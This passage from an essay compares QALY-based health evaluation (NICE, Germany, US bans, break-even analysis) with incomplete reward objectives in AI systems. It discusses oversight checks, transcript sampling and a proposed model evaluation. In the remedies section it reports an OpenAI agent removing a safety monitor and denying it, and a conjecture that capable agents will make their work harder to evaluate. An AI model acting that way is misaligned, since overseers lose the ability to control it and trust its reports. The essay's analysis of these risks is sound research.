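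QALYs can also affect American prices through other countries' decisions. Wahl, Siersbæk and colleagues (2026), in *QALY Use in Selected OECD Countries*, found that 15 of 19 high-income countries formally use QALYs when deciding which medicines to fund. The US government's proposed GLOBE scheme would tie some of what Medicare pays for drugs to foreign prices. PIPC (2026) argues that this would violate the Affordable Care Act. American drug companies commissioned the work by Wahl and colleagues and would lose money if prices fell, but the concern is reasonable. If a low utility weight reduced what another country would pay for a drug, Medicare could pay less as a result, even if no American official had calculated a QALY.

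Attempts to extend the ban have stalled. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208, almost entirely along party lines, to pass a bill covering all federal health programmes. As Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) reports, the Biden administration called it a backdoor attempt to weaken public health efforts, and a leading Democrat warned that drug companies could use it to challenge lower prices in court. A new version, introduced in June 2025, would also cover Medicaid and federal employees' insurance. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's tracking page, *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), showed no progress beyond referral to committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

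### Whether patients gained from the bans

Campaigners have documented harm that they attribute to QALYs, such as the years people with cystic fibrosis in the UK waited for new drugs. Neither PIPC's testimony nor the Massachusetts editorial gives figures showing that disabled patients received more treatment after a ban.

There is no strong reason to assume that disabled patients benefited from banning the QALY. A ban does not give an insurer more money, so the insurer will still refuse some treatments or make patients wait for them. Disabled patients benefit only if whatever replaces the QALY treats them better. The clearest case where they might have benefited is the transplant rule in Oregon's first plan, which excluded people with alcoholism from an operation that others with cirrhosis could have. Even there, the department suggested that the state could follow Medicare and require evidence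 that these patients had enough social support to complete rehabilitation.

Germany's large health system prices new drugs without relying on QALYs. A federal committee compares each new drug with the existing treatment for the same patients, looking at deaths, illness, quality of life and side effects. If the drug has an additional benefit, insurers and the manufacturer negotiate a price. If it does not, insurers still pay for it, but at a price tied to a reference level.

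John Harris would have less to object to in the German system, because its committee doesn't ask whether a year of a disabled woman's life is worth as much as a year of someone else's. The negotiators may still have to consider a similar question when they decide how much an extra year is worth, and they can do so without stating a weight.

*A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) matched 171 German and English assessments of the same cancer drugs for comparable patients. The German committee found an additional benefit in 59% of cases, while NICE recommended the drug in 91%, including conditional recommendations. German patients can usually get a drug even if the committee finds no additional benefit, so these figures don't mean that English patients had better access.

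In He and colleagues' study, the German committee was more likely to find an additional benefit when a drug lengthened survival, had fewer side effects or was designated as a treatment for a rare disease. Better quality of life had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Dropping the QALY therefore did not clearly lead the committee to give more weight to how patients live, at least for cancer drugs. The committee also considers only outcomes for the patient, so a family's grief counts no more than it does in a standard QALY analysis.

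### Committees that may overrule the number

NICE has always let its committees consider more than a treatment's cost per QALY. Under the rules in force in 2013, a committee normally based its decision on that figure if it was below £20,000. Above that, the committee could also consider whether the questionnaire had missed part of the benefit, whether the treatment was innovative, and whether it served the health service's aims beyond health. Above £30,000, the committee needed an increasingly strong case to recommend the treatment.

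Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, tested how often these considerations mattered. They divided NICE's published appraisals up to 2011 into separate decisions, each about one treatment for one group of patients. The cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of these decisions. Evidence from patient groups improved the predictions slightly, but not significantly in statistical terms. A smaller study by some of the same researchers had found that patient groups' submissions made a difference.

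| Cost per QALY | Estimated chance that NICE rejects the treatment |
|---|---|
| £27,000 | 25% |
| £40,000 | 50% |
| £52,000 | 75% |

These figures let us measure the influence of anything else a committee hears. If parents' testimony raised the chance of approval for a treatment costing £40,000 per QALY from 50% to 75%, it would have the same effect as cutting the cost to £27,000 per QALY. Dakin and colleagues found no reliable sign that patient groups had that kind of influence, although their data could not show whether a single powerful account had changed a committee's mind.

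Weak evidence or differences between diseases, rather than unmeasured goods, probably explain some of the other 18% of decisions. Unmeasured goods may also have influenced some of the 82%, because committees help decide which cost per QALY is the most plausible. In the asfotase alfa appraisal described earlier, the committee rejected figures for carers' health that made longer survival look less valuable. A researcher who saw only the final cost per QALY would think the committee had simply followed it.

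Dakin and colleagues suggest that such considerations may partly explain why NICE seemed to accept costs above its stated range of £20,000 to £30,000. British drug companies funded the study and have an interest in showing that NICE can pay more, but the estimates use NICE's published decisions.

More recent evidence on rare diseases suggests that committees prefer to replace a bad number with another one. *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* reports that committees agreed in 7 of 111 cases that the EQ-5D questionnaire was unsuitable for the patients. The companies then took utility weights from other sources, such as written descriptions of the disease or clinical experts.

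When committees do use their discretion, they may use it inconsistently. *Innovation as a value in healthcare priority-setting* describes how NICE committees judged whether drugs were innovative. One accepted a "small step-change" in treating heart disease as a substantial benefit, while another found a modest effect on a lung disease insufficient. A committee appraising an arthritis drug refused to count patients' greater productivity at work and at home, but several committees appraising hepatitis C drugs counted patients' improved earning capacity, contrary to NICE's policy.

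A patient with arthritis could reasonably ask why her ability to work counted for less. Grief or dignity could also be weighed unequally, particularly if one patient group can afford to send an eloquent speaker and another can't. Dakin and colleagues quote the health economist Culyer: "I do not think NICE is very good at weighing qualitative factors explicitly".

NICE has partly dealt with this by adopting firmer rules. *NICE and Fair?*, a history of its policies up to 2018, describes a gradual move away from general principles, which drew on the deliberations of a Citizens Council, and towards fixed rules such as the cost-effectiveness threshold. The council used to meet once or twice a year but had not met since 2015. Fixed rules make it easier to treat similar patients alike, but they leave less room for considerations that the rule-writers did not foresee.

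The National Council on Disability lists multi-criteria decision analysis as one alternative to the QALY. A committee using this method scores each option on several criteria, which could include dignity, and gives each criterion a weight. The committee would then have to decide how much dignity counts against survival or cost. That would revive the dispute over whether dignity belongs on a scale, but patients could see the weight and challenge it.

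### Asking how large the missing benefit must be

Break-even analysis avoids setting a weight in advance. An analyst adds up the costs and benefits that have a price, then works out how much the remaining benefits would have to be worth for the policy to break even. The decision-maker then judges whether they are worth at least that much.

The costs of the rule on rear-view cameras exceeded its priced benefits by $150 million on the most favourable estimates and $355 million on the least favourable. The benefits without a price had to make up the difference.

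The US Department of Justice applied the method to a harm that is even harder to price. In 2012 it issued national standards for preventing, detecting and responding to sexual abuse in prisons and other places of detention. In the rule, the department noted that people had long taken such abuse less seriously than abuse elsewhere, and that popular culture often treated it as a joke (Department of Justice, 2012). This is a good reason not to rely on a survey of what the public would pay to prevent it, since a low figure might show only that many respondents did not care about prisoners. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the department used a break-even analysis and concluded that the benefits "amply justified" the cost of full nationwide compliance.

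A hypothetical prison illustrates such a judgement. New safeguards would cost $1.2 million a year. Each assault causes $300,000 of harm that analysts can price, such as medical treatment, as well as humiliation and lasting fear, which they can't.

| Assaults prevented each year | Cost per assault prevented | What the unpriced harm of each assault must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200,000 | At least $900,000 |
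| 2 | $600,000 | At least $300,000 |
| 3 | $400,000 | At least $100,000 |
| 4 | $300,000 | Nothing |

If the safeguards prevented three assaults a year, most people would probably agree they were worth the money, without having to say exactly how bad a rape is. If they prevented only one, people might reasonably disagree, and the method would not settle the argument. The method works best when the required value is obviously too low or too high.

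The result also depends on how many assaults the safeguards would prevent, which the prison may not know, especially if many victims never report them. Officials can assume four if they want the safeguards or one if they oppose them, and still present the decision as a matter of arithmetic.

If the safeguards would prevent four or more assaults, the priced benefits already cover the cost, and a paragraph about prisoners' dignity wouldn't change the decision. This is a wider problem with asking officials to mention dignity. President Obama's 2011 executive order on regulation allowed American agencies to consider human dignity and to discuss it in words when they couldn't quantify it, but an agency can do this conscientiously and still make the same choice. One check is whether removing the discussion would change which option wins. It would have for the camera rule, whose priced benefits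 were lower than its costs.

Break-even analysis can make an agency take dignity into account. In Sunstein's example, wheelchair users would each pay $200 a year for accessible public bathrooms. If the alterations cost $300 a year per user, the agency should ask whether dignity and equal opportunity are worth at least another $100 per user. Wheelchair users could help answer that, and the agency would have to explain its decision if it said no. At $20,000 per user, the choice would be much harder, but an agency that refused would still know it was declining to pay for dignity and equal opportunity.

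A committee like NICE's could use the same calculation to make its discretion less arbitrary. Suppose a treatment costs £40,000 per QALY, each patient gains 2 QALYs, and the committee normally pays up to £30,000 per QALY. The treatment costs £20,000 more per patient than the committee would usually accept. If the committee approves it because dying patients can stay at home with their families, it is treating that benefit as worth at least £20,000 per patient. If another committee later refused to pay an extra £5,000 for the same benefit, patients could point to the first decision and ask for an explanation.

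## Which remedies could work for AI systems

Developers could copy each of these remedies. They could add terms to a reward function, as health economists added questions about loneliness or dignity. They could ban some actions by an agent, as Congress banned some uses of the QALY. A person could review an agent's decisions, as a NICE committee reviews a cost per QALY. A model's output could also include how much an unmeasured good would have to be worth to change the recommendation.

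The main difference is that people can check health evaluations for bad results, while reinforcement learning produces far more outputs than anyone could read. When counting parents' health made it look better for a baby with spinal muscular atrophy to die sooner, patient experts pointed this out. Drug companies do exploit the QALY by choosing favourable assumptions, but public analysts check their submissions. In reinforcement learning, if the reward mistakenly favours some outputs, training makes them more common, and the finished model repeats them with every user.

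### More terms in the reward

The home-care agency tried this with the objective a + 0.9b, which failed because it did not account for diminishing returns. If the objective used the square roots of a and b, a wrong weight would do much less harm.

| Weight on conversation | Conversation hours if every hour counts the same | Conversation hours with square roots | Clients' welfare with square roots |
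|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 45 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 12.5 |

Without conversation, welfare is only 10. With square roots, the software never drops conversation completely, however small its weight, because the first few minutes count so much. Using square roots would also have kept some customer satisfaction in the restaurant that Cross and colleagues described in 2026, though possibly far too little.

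The agency would also have to measure conversation. If a phone app counted minutes of speech, the software might favour clients who leave the television on. A survey of clients would have errors too, but a manager who reads a survey isn't searching thousands of schedules for the one with the most flattering answers.

Wang and Huang suggest a check that designers could run before release. For each quality that matters, they would calculate

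λ × (weight in the reward ÷ weight people give it) + (1 − λ)

where λ is how far the score drives the system's behaviour. Suppose λ is 0.8. If the reward gives a pleasant tone twice the weight people do, the result is 1.8, which predicts too much of it. Accuracy at half its proper weight gets 0.6. Dignity, if the reward omits it, gets 0.2, the lowest possible figure. Designers don't need to know how much people value dignity to calculate this, but someone has to think of putting it on the list. The check comes from theory, and Wang and Huang report no experiments with it.

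They also argue that wider evaluation and better-learned values are complements, so progress on one makes the other more worthwhile. But their inequality implies the opposite. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions of quality, wider evaluation reduced the loss at λ = 0.99 but increased it at λ = 0.5. If a model already acts largely on what people want, adding a few terms to its reward could therefore draw effort away from everything the reward still leaves out.

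### Leaving unnamed goods alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which the system leaves unchanged everything its objective doesn't name. Any gain in the objective is then a gain in human welfare, provided the objective values the named goods correctly.

At the fully staffed agency, protecting the 80 hours of conversation would leave the software nothing to change, because staff already spend the other 20 hours on logged tasks. The restriction would help much more in the version where staff spend 4 hours a day on logged tasks and 16 on conversation, and are idle for 80. The software could then raise logged hours to 84 without cutting conversation, which would raise welfare from 6 to 13.2. Without the restriction, welfare would reach only 10.

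This remedy is difficult because the system has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Some researchers have tried penalizing any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain hard to build. The remedy also preserves existing problems. For example, if a hospital ward had no curtains, nurses would go on washing patients in view of others.

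A fixed rule is simpler because it protects only goods that someone has named. American law restricts which numbers officials may use, whereas a rule for an AI agent usually restricts what it may do. Developers could also restrict which numbers a model receives, and this might work better with software than with people. An official can't forget a price based on a discriminatory measure after seeing it, but a developer can keep patients' utility weights out of a model's input. The model might still infer similar weights from a diagnosis.

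Written rules are less dependable. Agents in ODCV-Bench often broke their rules, although a single sentence against fraud worked in CoffeeBench. A rule is safer if ordinary software enforces it, for example by keeping the agent from ending the widow's call until she says she has no more questions. But no program can enforce "treat her with dignity", so software-enforced rules protect only the parts of dignity that someone can describe in advance.

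### People who revise the objective

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy, people check the results at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because before the first check the system could destroy a great deal of a good that the objective omits for a tiny gain in one that it includes.

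They prove that people can do better under four conditions:

- The system wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an unnamed good goes to a named one.
- At each check, people name the goods on which extra resources would currently do the most for welfare.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks.
- It doesn't interfere with people's ability to change the objective.

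The agency starts with 20 logged hours and 80 hours of conversation. At that point, one more logged hour would add about 0.11 to welfare, and one more hour of conversation about 0.06. The managers tell the software to raise logged hours and stop it at 50, where an extra hour of either kind would add the same amount. To do this, they only have to judge which kind of hour clients need more at the moment, without putting a number on the value of conversation. They can't overshoot by much if the software moves five hours a week and they check weekly, but if it moves all 80 hours before the first check, clients will already have lost all their conversation time.

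Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model. At each check, people name the most and least valuable uses of extra resources, and the system trades between those two and leaves everything else unchanged. This works only if the assumptions of both remedies hold, and each set is hard to meet.

The comparison with a NICE committee fails on the condition about speed. A committee considers one treatment at a time, while an agent at the benefits office closes 400 cases a week. If the agent treats eight of those people badly and a supervisor reads 20 of the week's transcripts at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the eight is about one in three. The supervisor would also have to recognise the problem, and a call that cut the widow short may just look efficient.

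The condition about interference may not hold either. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Wang and Huang conjecture, but haven't proved, that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

Developers can use public feedback to revise their written aims. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the company's published guidance, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they disagreed. Such a survey can help correct the company's stated aims, but it can't show whether a model is neglecting anyone.

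### Systems that are unsure what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Eckersley's argument that a system should always keep some uncertainty about its objective, though their model doesn't yet include such uncertainty. Uncertainty alone may not change what a system does. Suppose the agency's software treats an hour of conversation as equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.3 logged hours. The average is 0.9, so the software still schedules 100 logged hours, just as it would if it were certain of 0.9.

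The benefit comes from being able to ask the managers what their clients want. If they know, the software can schedule 100 logged hours in one case and 100 hours of conversation, worth 130, in the other, which raises its expected score from 100 to 115. But both schedules are extreme, so this remedy must be combined with diminishing returns, and it fails if the managers don't know.

When nobody can answer, the system could pursue its objective only to a limited degree, an approach that Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law supports.

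### Stating a break-even value

A model that recommends ward rules could add one sentence stating that barring visitors is better unless a family's presence at a death is worth more than 0.05 QALYs, or about 18 days of healthy life. The manager can then decide whether it is worth more than that. Anyone can check this figure from the inputs, even though the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

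The sentence would also give the families' side of the comparison a number, which might offset people's tendency to favour whatever has a number. A hurried manager could still mistake 18 days for an estimate of what the visits are worth.

American agencies that used break-even analysis knew which effects they had failed to price. A model that receives only infection figures may fail to identify any loss to families, and then it has no break-even value to calculate. Stating the break-even value is also no use if an agent acts without showing anyone its comparison, unless the agent has to stop and wait for a decision when the value is low.

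### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want chatbot companies to offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They describe three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view. The second uses another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The third asks users later and favours the conversations that left them with less regret. Training would also set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, so that high scores elsewhere couldn't offset them. To avoid paternalism, the proposal has users opt in to the mode and lets them overrule its advice.

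Anderson and colleagues did not train a system, so the benefit is untested. The follow-up survey would also become a new proxy objective. A model trained on a widow's ratings of her life might score well by steering her away from talking about her husband. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) share the aim of helping people flourish but warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. They would let people and communities decide what well-being means for them. Their paper, which has co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a research agenda.

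### Personal value profiles

A more modest remedy, fitting a model's advice to the user's own values, has been tested. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item questionnaire to score 959 Americans on 19 values. When someone asks for advice, one model identifies which values are at stake, and another is told to emphasise the two most important to that person. The researchers compared the values in the reply with the person's own ranking, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

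| What the model received | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 |
| The two most relevant values | 0.37 |
| The two most relevant values, plus extra training on each | 0.52 |

A language model produced these scores, and human readers saw a much smaller change. They rated how strongly the chosen values came through at 4.44 out of 6 for ordinary replies and 4.62 for replies from the version that used only a prompt. For the version with extra training, human ratings of logic fell from 4.10 to 3.88 out of 5.

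Such a profile might do little for patients and their families. The first model receives only the request, so it could classify a table of bed numbers and staffing costs as involving no values. The profile would also describe the values of the hospital manager making the request, not those of the people on the ward. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, which would help anyone trying to manipulate that person.

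### OpenAI's written values

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganized its public guidance for model behaviour around five values, including care and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Read broadly, care covers a dying patient's family even if they take no part in the conversation.

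The new guidance also covers side effects in more detail, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of leaving alone the goods that an objective doesn't name. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, although this may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity along with its style guidance.

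The guidance describes an aim, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI has also yet to publish results from the training methods it is exploring. An earlier paper, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' own published rules and found shortfalls of up to 20%. Even full compliance would not show that patients or families were better off.

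### A test with matched cases

Researchers could find out much more by giving models the same loss in different forms. Suppose that bereaved relatives and patients, after hearing about both the visits and the infections, value a family's presence at a death at 0.1 QALYs, or about five weeks of healthy life. If 200 patients die on the wards over a winter, barring visitors costs families 20 QALYs. A model would see this loss in one of three forms:

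- As a number: barring visitors costs families 20 QALYs.
- In words: relatives consider being there as important as about five weeks of good health.
- By implication: the rule bars all visitors, and about 200 patients die on these wards each winter.

The researchers would then vary the health gained by barring visitors, from 1 QALY to 100. A model that valued a family's presence as much as the people surveyed did would start barring visitors at about 20 QALYs. If it started at 6 when the loss was only implied, it would be valuing a family's presence at 0.03 QALYs, or about 11 days of full health. Similar cases could test dignity, using the ward where nurses wash patients in view of others.

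In each case, the model would be either asked for advice or told to weigh costs and benefits, and it would be given no target, an easy target or a hard one. That makes 18 combinations. Some cases should also describe the health gains in words, so that a preference for numbers isn't mistaken for a low regard for families. Every case needs several versions, since wording can change a model's answers a great deal. In another set, the model should enter the visiting rules into a simulated hospital system, because models' priorities can change when they act.

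Hospital managers should answer the same cases as the model. Their answers would show whether the model does worse than the people it might replace, though they wouldn't define what counts as neglect.

| View | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objectives produce neglect | The weight falls as the target gets harder, even when protecting the good costs almost nothing | The weight survives hard targets and training on a reward that omits the good |
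| Language models already carry these values | The weight is within the range people give in all three forms | The weight falls below that range when the loss is only implied |
| Neglect depends on the instruction or target | The weight is within the range in open advice but below it under a cost-benefit instruction or a target | The weight is the same in every condition |
| These goods have no place on a scale | Informed people refuse the trade at any number of QALYs, or have no consistent switching point | Most people switch at clear points |
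| Repairs can reduce neglect | A break-even sentence or a rule brings the weight into the range | Repairs help only when the loss already has a number |

Clear switching points would show only that people can make such trades consistently. Raz could still reply that people who make them have misunderstood companionship.

Putting a target in a prompt is also a milder form of optimization than training a model on it. Researchers could therefore train a small model on a reward that counts only patients' QALYs and retest it on the same cases at intervals during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that the weight the model gives to families would keep falling towards zero. If that weight levelled off well above zero, the model would have kept some of what it had learned from human writing.
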